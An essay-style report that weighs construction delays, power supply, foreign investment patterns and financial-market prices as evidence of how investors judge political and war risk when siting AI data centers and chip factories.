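Delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Electricity costs less than 5% of annual revenue in the baseline. Differences in wages and land prices matter even less, because about 80% of the capital cost is computing equipment that sells at similar prices everywhere. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now", referring to the availability of power rather than its price.

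A large data center takes about 22 months to go from project approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most other countries in the study take two to three years. These estimates average two ways of powering the site, a grid connection and temporary on-site gas turbines, and assume a favorable location such as Texas. They exclude the early search for land and permits and the year or so a site needs to reach full capacity. They are also partly based on announced schedules, which tend to slip.

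Investors seem to use similar cutoffs. Werlé and colleagues report that investors look for places where the first megawatts can run within 12 to 24 months and a site can grow to between one and five gigawatts. Of the five countries with published estimates, only the UAE and the United States meet the time requirement. A company that applied it strictly would rule out Germany without considering German politics.

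The baseline ranks the UAE first, 3.5% above the United States, and Germany last. Finland, Canada and India are close enough behind the United States that a one-year American delay, which costs about 5%, would put all three ahead of it. These gaps are far too small to explain why the United States has 72% of the compute while Finland, Canada and India each have little. The mismatch arises partly because the model describes a medium-sized site. A gigawatt campus needs a grid, a gas supply and a construction industry able to support it, and few countries have all three. American companies also know how to build at home, have most of their staff there and need no export license for the chips. The economic explanation therefore gets the order of countries roughly right, but much of the concentration is due to habit, scale and the companies' nationality.

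### The United States

OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio shows how builders deal with a shortage of power. In August 2026 the company signed a 20-year lease on a site at a former uranium processing plant (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). SB Energy, a unit of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will own and operate the campus, which will be supported by at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. It plans to build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and construction will run through 2032.

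The lease covers about four generations of chips and looks like a confident two-decade bet on Ohio, although Nvidia carries part of the risk. It has backed the financing of the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia would pay any shortfall in its value up to $105 billion. Nvidia gains from selling chips to the campus, so its guarantee may reflect expected chip sales more than confidence in Ohio.

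Many developers are building their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), by a campaign group, counts 177 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that developers plan for their data centers' own use, enough to power about 65% of American homes. Renewable sources would supply less than 20% of the energy from developers' own power projects by 2032. Relying on the grid is slower. New power sources took five years on average to connect in 2023, against less than two years in 2000–2007, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive. A country with plentiful gas that lets developers burn it on site therefore has an advantage in attracting data centers, whether or not it is likely to stay at peace.

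Companies also build data centers near existing networks and customers. Northern Virginia is still the world's largest market for hyperscale data centers, according to TechRadar's *America now dominates the world's biggest AI data centers*, although newer projects are spreading to Texas and other states. Chen and colleagues divided the electricity that data centers might need in 2030 by each region's generating capacity. They expect a region to need new transmission lines or backup supply when this ratio reaches 0.25. The ratio is between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia, above 0.25 in Oregon, and below 0.10 in Texas.

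The main political risk to data centers in the United States is local opposition. In March 2026 Gallup found that 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area, and a Pew survey that summer found that 54% thought data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* includes both figures and lists eight projects that residents or courts had contested, blocked or stopped by November. The map shows 96 large AI sites operating or under construction, and it shows such disputes affecting almost none of them. The site's staff compiled the list of eight by hand, so the real number of disputes is certainly higher.

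Some state governments have joined in. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order on hyperscale data centers in July 2026. Months later, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*, the state had still not decided whether the order covers a 500-megawatt project by the developer Stream near land of the Tonawanda Seneca. The tribe and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, are fighting the project in court. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* called data centers a major issue in the November midterm elections. But Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* concluded the same month that many giant sites were going ahead despite the opposition.

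A moratorium does less damage than a war because it usually comes before the company has spent most of its money. A developer that meets resistance in New York loses time and the money it spent on planning, then tries Texas. The delay can still be serious for the country as a whole. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. American opposition could therefore push data centers abroad, and someone looking only at the foreign sites might mistake frustration with American permits for growing trust in the host countries.

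### Europe

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the European Union (EU) has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and all the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than New Carlisle alone. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center*, made a similar count in December and found that the EU's known AI sites were smaller in total than Elon Musk expected Colossus 2 to be within about a month.

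Europe's slow pace explains much of this. In June 2025 OpenAI received its first Nvidia chips in Abilene, and the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories", large computing clusters that it wants to support with public money. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 of the chips, while the Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals. A year after the program began, nobody had started construction.

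Within Europe, the location of data centers depends largely on access to electricity. Germany has one of the continent's most congested grids, and some developers are reportedly moving to Belgium to avoid the wait for a connection. In Britain, a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere. Abundant energy attracts builders to the Nordic countries, as it does to Canada and Australia, according to Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race*. Finland's cool climate also lowers cooling costs. France has prepared sites for large AI data centers so that developers can start quickly, and it has a gigawatt-scale project. Ireland, long a favorite of American technology companies, has little room for more data centers. Chen and colleagues estimate that by 2030 its data centers could need the equivalent of nearly half of its generating capacity.

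All this would mean that Europe's share is small because of cables and permits. The sites that companies do build there are more interesting, because their expected revenue has to make up for the delay. In one model, an 18-month delay would cost an American data center $877 million, almost 9% of its value, while 5% more revenue would raise its value by 8.5%. Germany is about 18 months slower than the United States, so customers would need to pay only about 5% extra for computing there to make up for the wait. Banks and ministries that want computing at home might well pay that, so a mild expectation among some customers that rules will diverge is enough to justify a German data center.

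### Southeast Asia and India

Singapore has the region's best network connections and a reputation for political stability, but it has little land and no cheap source of power. Its government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and since 2022 has allowed only limited new capacity. Much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where land and electricity are easier to get. Sites there can serve Singaporean customers with hardly any extra delay, so a company may well build in Johor even if it thinks Singapore is safer.

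Malaysia's capacity is still modest by American standards. Europe 2031 lists it with Australia and Japan among the countries planning sites of several hundred megawatts, much smaller than the gigawatt campuses in the Gulf and India. American chip licensing also affects how much Malaysia can host. Chen and colleagues attribute growth in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Japan to government policy and local demand, and growth in North America to the search for renewable power.

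Foreign ownership makes the region's map even harder to interpret. According to Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Vietnamese companies hold one position in the AI supply chain, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Swiss companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Counting by location therefore credits Vietnam with decisions that foreign companies made, and may miss Swiss companies' views of the countries where they operate.

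India has announced as much gigawatt-scale capacity as the UAE but has a record of slow construction. Colt, a data center company, took six years after buying land in Mumbai to start running a 100-megawatt site. OpenAI opened the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months, though the two periods were probably measured from different stages. Long-distance power lines in India typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. If India could build as fast as the UAE, the Carnegie model would rank it above the United States. India's low share of compute today is weak evidence that investors doubt its stability, because slow power line construction and land disputes would also explain it.

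### The Gulf, and what cheap and fast can pay for

Before the 2026 war, the Gulf had many projects besides the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's Humain aimed for 1.9 gigawatts of data centers and had agreements with Nvidia and AMD for 500 megawatts each. DataVolt planned a $5 billion, 1.5-gigawatt campus with no net carbon emissions at Oxagon, a new industrial city on the Red Sea. Microsoft promised to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE by 2029. Werlé and colleagues, whose paper promotes the region, attribute the investment to leasing costs up to 50% below the world average, low taxes and power tariffs, quick permits and plentiful land. They add that about three billion people live within 2,000 miles.

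These advantages are much smaller in the Carnegie model, which gives the UAE a 3.5% edge over the United States. Under the break-even equation, with a 10% discount rate, a twelve-year life and a total loss if disaster strikes, that edge offsets an extra hazard of at most about 0.7% a year. A company that thought the annual hazard was even one percentage point higher in the UAE than in Texas would have done better in Texas, if Texas had room.

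If the American site would instead open a year late, the UAE's advantage grows to about 9%, and the break-even hazard rises to about 1.9% a year. A company with no American site available at any price could accept a much higher hazard. The same Abu Dhabi announcement could therefore come from a company that thinks the Gulf is almost as safe as Texas, or from one that thinks it is several times riskier but cannot get more power in the United States. To tell which, an observer would need to know what else the company could have built that year.

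A fall in a country's share of new projects, like a company's change of plan, would be easier to interpret, but only if waiting times and power prices had stayed the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated waiting times only once, in 2026, so their data can't yet be used to tell whether waits have changed. Political instability, the suspected cause of such a fall, is also hard to measure. Prabhakar and colleagues found no single measure of political stability that their sources supported for all eight jurisdictions they compared.

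Chen and colleagues found that Amazon had the widest geographic spread of the six firms, while Apple concentrates on the United States. Some of that spread may be hedging, but companies also build near customers, and cloud customers are in many countries. A company following its customers would build roughly in proportion to local demand, while one that wants a reserve would build more than local customers need, in a place with good connections, and serve users elsewhere from it. Counting machines alone will not separate the two motives. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many run as cloud services.

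The map also reflects few independent opinions. Five companies own over two thirds of the world's AI compute, and Google alone holds roughly a quarter. If Google left a country for reasons of its own, that country's share of compute could fall sharply even if no other investor changed its mind.

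## Whether foreign investment follows political alignment

The data center map reflects the choices of a handful of companies, but economists have records of hundreds of thousands of other foreign direct investment (FDI) projects, in which a company builds, expands or buys a business abroad. They can use these records to test whether companies avoid countries whose governments are at odds with their home government. If political disagreements affect the locations of factories, offices and mines, they probably affect the locations of data centers and fabs too.

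### UN votes and 300,000 projects

Aiyar, Malacrino and Presbitero (2024), in *Investing in Friends*, studied more than 300,000 greenfield projects (new facilities and expansions, not takeovers) from 2003 to 2022. Their data come from fDi Markets, a Financial Times service that collects announcements from the press, industry groups and investment agencies. After they dropped tax havens, the data covered 157 source countries and 176 destinations.

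The measure of political distance comes from votes in the UN General Assembly. A statistical model uses each government's yes, no and abstain votes to place it on a single scale, and the distance between two countries is the gap between their positions. The model corrects for changes in the topics put to a vote, so a country should move along the scale only when its preferences change. Japan and South Korea are close together, and Britain and Russia are far apart.

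The rest of the method is a gravity model, named for the idea that large, nearby economies attract each other's business as large, nearby masses attract each other. For a source country s, a destination d and a year t, it has roughly this form:

projects = exp(α × political distance + β × other ties + source-year effect + destination-year effect) × error

The other ties are physical distance, a shared language, similar legal origins and colonial history. The source-year effect controls for anything that makes companies from one country invest more everywhere in a given year, such as a boom at home. The destination-year effect controls for anything about a country that attracts or deters all investors that year.

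The destination-year effect limits what the results can show about war. If companies everywhere decide that Taiwan has become more dangerous, that term absorbs the whole change and α stays the same. The estimate of α depends only on differences between investors, such as German companies avoiding a country where Indian companies still invest. Aiyar and colleagues' main result therefore measures how bad relations between two particular governments affect investment, and it leaves out any general fear of war.

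Their estimate of α is about −0.12. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of political distance, roughly from the gap between Japan and South Korea to the gap between Britain and Russia, goes with about 15% fewer projects and a 20–25% lower dollar value. Physical distance and language are stronger influences. By the same estimates, doubling the physical distance between two countries goes with 34% fewer projects, and a shared language goes with 63% more.

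Aiyar and colleagues also compared strategic sectors with the rest. Their list of strategic sectors includes semiconductors, telecommunications infrastructure, critical minerals and drug ingredients, plus industries whose executives often talk about bringing production home. It does not name data centers. The same increase in political distance is associated with about 14% fewer projects in strategic sectors and 12% fewer in the others. Aiyar and colleagues conclude that politics matters more in strategic sectors, but the difference between the two figures is smaller than the margin of error on either.

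The average also combines groups of investors with very different results. For companies from emerging and developing countries, the same increase in distance is associated with at least a quarter fewer projects. For companies from advanced economies, the estimate is about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the margin of error is wide enough to include the overall average. The 15% average may therefore not apply to American companies, which lead foreign investment in data centers.

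### Do investors now expect blocs?

If investors thought the world was splitting into rival blocs, they should invest less and less in countries politically distant from their own. A simple count seems to show this. Aiyar and colleagues sorted countries into five equal groups by how much their votes differ from American votes, then counted the projects in which the investor's country and the host country were in the same group. These projects made up more than 35% of the total in every year and more than 50% in 2021 and 2022.

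The 20% benchmark, meant to show what would result if politics did not matter, is too low. Rich democracies vote alike and do much of the world's investing, so they would often invest in one another even if no company cared about politics. The rise over time is better evidence that investment follows political alignment. Relative to a similar measure of geographic closeness, the concentration of investment among politically aligned countries grew by about 60% in strategic sectors between 2003 and 2022, and by 20% in other sectors.

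The gravity model shows a less dramatic change over time. The same increase in political distance was associated with about 21% fewer projects in 2003–2008, 11% fewer in 2009–2017 and 16% fewer in 2018–2022. The increase in this effect after 2017 is statistically significant and coincides with the trade war between the United States and China. But companies were at least as sensitive to politics in the early 2000s, when few people expected the world to divide into blocs.

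Later research has found further separation. *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024) found that after the war in Ukraine began, trade, FDI and portfolio investment (holdings of foreign shares and bonds) between politically distant blocs fell significantly relative to flows within blocs. *Geopolitical Fragmentation and Friendshoring*, a World Bank study by Grover and Vézina, found that new projects, takeovers and the activity of foreign subsidiaries had become more sensitive to political differences, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Their use of several measures helps because the IMF, the OECD, UNCTAD and several consultancies have mostly relied on announced greenfield projects, often from the same database, so agreement among those organizations is weaker confirmation than it appears.

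UNCTAD also considered another explanation, that companies want shorter supply lines. Among the largest investors, the share of manufacturing investment going to nearby countries has not generally risen, with the United States as the main exception. So far, political alignment has influenced where manufacturing moves more than proximity has.

Investors seem to give more weight to unfriendly relations than they did ten years ago. This may reflect fear of tariffs, sanctions or refused licenses as much as fear of war. An effect of 16% leaves most of the investment in place, which suggests that investors don't expect a complete split. A company that expected to lose everything on the other side of a divide would stop investing there.

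### Beliefs and government orders

Investment between rivals can also fall because governments forbid it or pay companies to go elsewhere. The number of economies that screen foreign investment for national security doubled from 26 in 2019 to 52 in 2025, according to UNCTAD. Governments reject fewer than 1% of the projects they screen, but some investors probably avoid sensitive sectors without ever applying, and nobody knows how many. Recorded subsidies to individual firms rose from $271 billion in 2015–2019 to $779 billion in 2020–2024. The United States and others also restrict outward investment and technology exports. Researchers can't use a gravity model to distinguish companies that stay away because they are worried from companies that are obeying a rule.

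*Political Ideology and International Capital Allocation* (Kempf, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares American banks with one another. It assigns each bank to the party that received more than 55% of its political donations, and scores foreign parties as left or right from their election manifestos. The sample covers 30 banks that made 19,209 loans to companies in 42 countries between 2000 and 2018. When Canada's Liberals defeated the Conservatives in 2015, the Canadian government became ideologically more distant from Republican-leaning banks and closer to Democratic-leaning ones. American rules and the Canadian economy were the same for both groups, so they can't explain a difference in how the groups' lending changed.

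After such elections, the banks that had moved further away ideologically cut their lending to the country by 22% relative to the others, about $36 million per half-year for the average bank. They also charged about 0.28 percentage points more interest. Their borrowers were no more likely to default, so riskier customers do not seem to explain the banks' extra caution. These banks also became more likely to lower their growth forecasts for the country, which suggests that ideology had changed their view of its economy.

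Kempf and colleagues found a similar shift among managers of American mutual funds. Managers who became more politically distant from a country's government reduced that country's share of their portfolios by 0.26 percentage points relative to managers who became closer. They also found that portfolio holdings between two countries were 3.7% lower when their governing parties were one standard deviation further apart politically. This second result is weaker evidence because it doesn't compare investors from the same country.

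The effects on a whole country are modest. If every American bank active in an average country went from aligned to misaligned, the country's companies would lose about $540 million of loans per half-year, compared with about $8.3 billion in lending from domestic banks. The estimates are less certain for Asia and emerging markets than for Europe and the Americas.

Still, the study suggests that an implicit forecast may partly reflect the forecaster's own politics. Averaging over hundreds of investors would cancel some of that bias, but few companies build AI data centers. The same method could in principle separate these companies' beliefs from government orders. If two hyperscalers faced the same American export rules in the same country and only one expanded there, the rules could not explain the difference. But with four or five companies, it would be hard to rule out differences in their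 customers or access to power as the cause.

### Foreign money in data centers and chips

Foreign investment in AI has grown too recently for the studies above to cover much of it. Strategic sectors, which UNCTAD defines to include AI as well as critical minerals, clean energy technology and advanced fields such as robotics, rose from 16% of the value of announced greenfield projects worldwide in 2020 to 44%, or $576 billion, in 2025. AI infrastructure and related technologies accounted for about three fifths of that $576 billion, or roughly a quarter of all greenfield investment. Data centers took more than a fifth of the worldwide total in 2025, over $270 billion, according to an UNCTAD report republished by eTrade for all, a development partnership. France, the United States and South Korea were the main hosts.

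The table shows UNCTAD's figures for the whole period from 2020 to 2025.

| Sector | Largest investors | Largest hosts |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure and related technologies | United States 46%, EU 11%, UAE 9% | EU 30%, United States 9%, India 8% |
| Semiconductors | Taiwan 45%, United States 28%, South Korea 10% | United States 47%, EU 17%, Japan 9% |

The companies had reasons other than political alignment to invest in these countries, although most of the hosts are American allies and the pattern looks like one bloc investing in itself. UNCTAD notes that companies often build data centers near users to shorten response times and comply with laws that keep data in the country. An American company that serves German banks from Frankfurt would probably build there whether or not it expected the world to divide into blocs. In semiconductors, a third of all announced investment went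 from Taiwan to the United States, where the government offered large subsidies.

The table also leaves out most of the capacity, because FDI data cover only investment that crosses a border. An American hyperscaler that builds in Texas does not appear, nor does a Chinese company that builds in China. The United States received only 9% of foreign AI investment, but about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone there. The data therefore exclude building at home, which may be the strongest sign of distrust in foreign locations.

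What remains depends on very few projects. In 2025 the largest foreign data center project was a $43 billion campus in France by MGX, an investment fund from the UAE, followed by a $41 billion project in Brazil by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Together they account for nearly a third of the $270 billion. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's $100 billion expansion in the United States alone made up about 7% of all greenfield investment announced worldwide that year. One canceled campus could therefore change a country's rank, and no statistical method can find a reliable trend in so few decisions.

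### Announced and built

All these figures count announcements. UNCTAD treats them as a record of investors' intentions, since companies spend the money over several years and may delay, shrink or cancel a project. The dollar amounts in the database are often estimates. When Aiyar and colleagues compared the database's totals for each country and year with recorded FDI inflows, the correlation was 0.54, so the announcements account for less than a third of the variation in the inflows.

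Announced foreign investment and recorded inflows can move in opposite directions. In France, companies announced more than $90 billion of greenfield projects in 2025, up from less than $30 billion the year before, and two AI campuses made up about two thirds of the total. Recorded inflows fell by almost half, to $22 billion. The two measures differ because inflows include takeovers and loans within companies, and most of the campus money will arrive later, if at all. In India, inflows rose 44% while announcements fell by a third.

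There is no reliable completion rate for AI projects. In UNCTAD's 2026 survey of 99 investment promotion agencies, 60% reported cancellations or reductions linked to geopolitical or trade tensions in the previous three years, and 55% reported expansions. These percentages count agencies with at least one such project, so they don't measure the share of projects that failed.

### Countries that deal with both sides

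Economists call a country a "connector" if it trades with and receives investment from rival blocs. The Gulf states and much of Southeast Asia are the obvious candidates. If companies expected a hard split, these countries might lose investment because each side would doubt their loyalty, or they might gain it as intermediaries between blocs that could no longer deal directly.

Unaligned countries have so far kept a broadly stable share of strategically sensitive FDI, and since 2020 that share has been larger than the Chinese bloc's. FT Locations, the Financial Times business behind the fDi Markets data, estimates that the American bloc received about 71% of this investment in 2025. If the three groups cover the whole world, unaligned countries received at least 14%. Investment in the Chinese bloc has fallen markedly, mostly because companies from American-aligned countries pulled back.

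The connectors are easier to see in ordinary manufacturing. By UNCTAD's count, Mexico was among the top five destinations in 2021–2025 for each of the five largest sources of manufacturing investment: the EU, China, the United States, South Korea and Japan. Vietnam was on the Chinese, South Korean and Japanese lists. Total FDI into Southeast Asia rose from $222 billion in 2024 to $244 billion in 2025, and Malaysia's inflows rose by 51%. But the region is still exposed to trade tensions, and announced investment in the industries most dependent on international supply chains fell by more than half, to $14 billion.

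Investment in Southeast Asia weakens the idea that investors expect two closed blocs. A factory in Vietnam with Chinese parts and American customers is valuable only while China and the United States both tolerate it, so the companies that build such factories must think this is likely to last at least until they recover their money. The region also attracts companies that are leaving China because of tariffs, so the same factory can be a sign that its owner fears a divide and is confident that Vietnam can stay out of it.

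AI data centers follow political alignment less closely, because the best chips come from the American side. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Microsoft had a $5.5 billion project in the UAE in 2025. Gulf and Southeast Asian governments often vote against the United States at the UN, so a gravity model would treat these as investments in politically distant countries. But the hosts have accepted a dependence on American technology that brings them closer to the American bloc in computing than in UN voting. ByteDance's plans in Brazil suggest that a Chinese company can also build on a large scale in an unaligned country.

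The Gulf also differs from Southeast Asia because it is a large source of AI investment. The UAE supplied 9% of the world's foreign AI investment in 2020–2025, and its largest projects were in France and the United States. Danger in the UAE could disrupt those projects, and that risk would not be visible in a study of the host countries alone. UNCTAD expects the 2026 Middle East war to make Gulf investors more cautious about new commitments abroad and more focused on needs at home. If MGX scaled back its French campus for that reason, recorded investment in France would fall even though investors' views of France had not changed.

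## What share prices, bonds and insurance say about war risk

Traders and insurers can change their view of a country every day, while a company chooses a site once. Their prices could also reflect a fear of war that all investors share, which gravity models of foreign investment can't separate from everything else that affects a country. These prices help an outsider judge the risk of war only if investors can see wars coming, and in the best-known case they did not.

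### London in July 1914

In 1914 London was the world's largest capital market, and its investors were among the best-informed people in the world. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) collects the yields on the great powers' bonds for the weeks before the First World War. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, so fear of war should have pushed yields up after June 28, when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne.

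| Government bonds | June 26 | July 17 | July 24 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

On July 24, 1914, eight days before Germany declared war on Russia, British and Russian bond yields were the same as before the assassination. Only Austrian bonds had clearly weakened. Investors panicked in the last week before the war. The interest rate on first-class commercial bills nearly doubled to 5%, the Vienna exchange closed on July 27, and London and New York had closed by July 31. London did not reopen until January. Shipping insurers had given the first warning by raising their premiums after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia.

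Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, asked why political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He considered the spread of the gold standard, closer financial integration and changes in the powers' budgets, but found the growing separation of national bond markets a better explanation. That still could not explain why London reacted so slowly in 1914. His 2008 paper adds that credit was plentiful and that nobody had a sound basis for estimating the probability of a great war. It also suggests that investors learn mainly from the past 25 years or so. By 1914, the European powers had not fought a major war with each other in that time.

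Still, bond prices can stay nearly flat even when investors see some risk of war. British bonds had lost 9.3% by the end of 1914. An investor who saw a 10% chance of such a loss would have marked the bonds down by less than 1%, raising the yield from 3.33% to about 3.36%. Ordinary weekly changes that June were just as large. By 1920, an investor in British bonds had lost 46% after inflation. A 10% chance of that loss would have raised the yield to about 3.5%, which is more than it moved before the final week. London's investors therefore either thought a great war very unlikely or expected a short one. Ferguson notes that the illusion of a short war was more common among financiers than among soldiers.

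### Surprise and error

In the discussion published with Ferguson's 2008 paper, the economist Richard Cooper argued that if major wars really are very unlikely, markets that almost ignore them may be pricing them correctly. In the same way, betting against a double six is not a mistake just because the dice then come up double six. Ferguson partly agrees, writing that the war was not a high-probability event in advance and that historians make it look inevitable by tracing its causes backward.

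William Nordhaus objected to Ferguson's choice of cases. Someone who studies only the wars that became enormous will find that markets underestimated them, because the sample leaves out crises that ended without a major war. He would have included border incidents and rumors of war. Hélène Rey pointed out that Ferguson's evidence consists of four cases (the two world wars, Korea and the Cuban missile crisis), each with a different story. She added that several of his warning signs, including soaring commodity prices, appeared in 2008 for reasons unrelated to war.

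The 1930s show that investors sometimes see a war coming. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935, before German troops entered the Rhineland. Investors had vivid memories of the previous war, and Hitler was openly breaking treaties. Yet their experience of the first war misled them about what to buy. British shares had done badly in the First World War and American shares well, but in the Second World War British shares did better than American ones after inflation. A company that correctly foresees a war can also misjudge which countries it will damage.

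A sharp fall in a country's asset prices is worth investigating, even if it often has another cause. Stable prices are weaker evidence about war risk, because prices can stay stable even when the chance of war is high enough to worry the owner of a chip factory.

### What political tension costs Taiwanese companies

Taiwan offers a better test because its relations with China have produced many scares but no war. *Hurting without Hitting* (He, Nielsson and Wang, 2015) studied political events since 1995 that harmed those relations without violence, such as politicians' speeches and statements. Taiwanese shares fell by about 4% in total over the day of such an event and the next trading day, and the loss persisted. If fear of war caused the whole fall, and investors expected war to make the shares worthless, they had raised their estimate of the chance of war by about four percentage points.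 If they expected war to halve the shares' value, the rise was about eight points.

Investors might also fear that China will punish Taiwanese companies economically, by blocking their exports or harassing their mainland businesses. He and colleagues separated this fear from fear of war by comparing companies. War would do more damage near the likely conflict zones, so fear of war should hurt companies there more. Economic punishment can be aimed at individuals, so fear of it should hurt companies whose founders or managers support the pro-independence parties, especially if those companies sell or invest a lot on the mainland.

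Shares in companies near potential conflict zones fell further, and so did shares in pro-independence companies with mainland business. He and colleagues also checked whether Chinese shoppers might be responsible for the second drop. Companies that sold branded consumer goods on the mainland were no more vulnerable than others, so the pressure probably came from the Chinese government.

An invasion or blockade would hurt companies all over Taiwan, and comparing companies within Taiwan cannot detect a loss they all share. The extra fall near the conflict zones is therefore a minimum estimate of how much the fear of war lowered share prices. For the same reason, the study can't show how much of the 4% came from each fear.

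Foreign shareholders also react to wars elsewhere. In *Geo-political Risks and Foreign Institutional Investors*, Chang, Chiang and colleagues found that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 30% of Taiwanese companies with the most foreign shareholders did worse than the 30% with the fewest, by about 0.4 percentage points a day. Foreign institutions' stakes in the more foreign-owned group later fell by about 15%. The selling could reflect a fear that Taiwan would be invaded next, or a need for cash in a global scare. It had most effect on companies whose shares are volatile and easy to trade, which funds that want cash would sell first. Chang and colleagues did not run the same comparison in a country that faces no threat of invasion, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

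### Taiwan's markets in 2026

Taiwan's share index, the Taiex, rose 59.25% in the first half of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Stock trading accounts hit new peak amid Taiex surge* (2026). This is poor evidence that investors had stopped worrying about war, because TSMC makes up about 44% of the index and demand for AI chips was lifting its profits. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a ruinous war by five percentage points over the same months, the index would still have risen about 51%, and nobody could have told from that rise that they were more worried.

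Foreigners were selling during part of this boom. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts biggest point gain ever on strong tech stock rebound* reported that they were net sellers even on the day in July when the index made its record point gain. The market site AskFuzz put their withdrawals for that month at $22.95 billion. A global fund that keeps a fixed share of its money in Taiwan has to sell after a rise of 60%, whatever it thinks of China's intentions. Selling is therefore a sign of fear only if funds also lower the share they plan to hold, which daily trading data don't show.

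TSMC's shares trade in Taipei and also in New York, as American depositary receipts (ADRs), which are certificates that represent Taipei shares. The New York price is usually higher. The gap was 24.6% in December 2024 and passed 30% at one point in 2025. Both securities are claims on the same company, so the loss of its factories would hurt both. In a crisis, they could differ only in how hard it is to trade them or move the money, so the gap could reflect that difference but not the risk to the factories.

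Ordinary market factors explain the gap between TSMC's US and Taiwan share prices better than war risk does. Bloomberg's *US Investors Pay Biggest Premium for TSMC Shares in Two Months* (2024) attributes the usual gap to easier access for foreigners and membership of popular indexes, and the Taipei Times (2026) adds purchases by exchange-traded funds. The gap shrank from 26% in December to 13.7% in May 2026, according to *TSMC Narrows ADR Premium to 13.7% and Gains 20–50% Efficiency*. One reason, according to Whalesbook's *TSMC Local Rally Shrinks ADR Premium as Regulators Open Doors*, was that Taiwan let local funds hold up to 25% of their money in one company instead of 10%. The gap can therefore change even when war risk does not.

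Investors can also buy insurance against a government's default, through contracts called credit default swaps. In the discussion of Ferguson's paper, the economist Lawrence Summers showed how much guesswork it takes to estimate the chance of default from their price. In April 2008 ten-year protection on American government debt cost 0.15% a year. If the seller could pay only one time in three after a default, and bondholders would recover half their money, that price implies a yearly chance of default of 0.9%, or about 9% over ten years. Such contracts are of little use for judging the risk to Taiwan, whose government has hardly borrowed abroad. A rich Gulf state could go on paying its debts while drones hit its data centers, so a low price for default insurance there would not mean that the sites were safe.

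Prediction markets give the most direct estimate of war risk. On April 11, 2026, the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 4% by the end of June, 7% by the end of September and 9% by the end of the year, according to Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026). The year-end figure is equivalent to about 12% a year, almost three times the break-even hazard of 4.2% for a five-year asset that earns a 10% bonus. Taken literally, it would mean that a bonus of that size does not justify building in Taiwan.

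The figure is probably too high. Someone who bet against an invasion in April had to tie up 91 cents for almost nine months to win 9. If a safe deposit pays 4% a year, that person would have little reason to make the bet at a price of 3%, even if certain that no invasion was coming, because the deposit would earn about as much. The market is also small. About $11 million changed hands in 30 days on the year-end question, according to Scrollnews' *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, so the owner of a $28 billion chip factory could not insure it there. Prediction markets have sometimes agreed with larger ones, though this doesn't show that either is right. Justin Wolfers, another participant in the 2008 discussion, had found with Eric Zitzewitz that certain stock options closely tracked a prediction market on whether the United States would go to war with Iraq.

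### Disasters that nobody can hedge

Prices may barely move even when investors believe a disaster is possible, because selling would not protect them. Ferguson explains the markets' mild reaction to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 this way. A nuclear war would have made shares, bonds and cash all worthless, so there was no point in exchanging one for another. Rey doubted this, since people who really expected the end of the world should have spent their savings. Barry Eichengreen doubted that the reaction was so mild. On the day of President Kennedy's speech, the Dow Jones index fell 1.85% on rumors before he spoke, and it fell another 2% the next day.

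An investor who sells TSMC shares to buy shares in Nvidia, a California company, would still lose heavily in a war over Taiwan, because Nvidia relies on TSMC to make its chips. If such a war had a 5% chance of happening and would wipe out 80% of the value of both companies, both share prices would be 4% lower than they would otherwise be, and comparing them would not reveal the risk. An observer can detect fear of war only by comparing the prices of assets that the war would harm with the prices of assets that it would spare. The more the world economy depends on Taiwan's factories, the fewer assets a war would spare.

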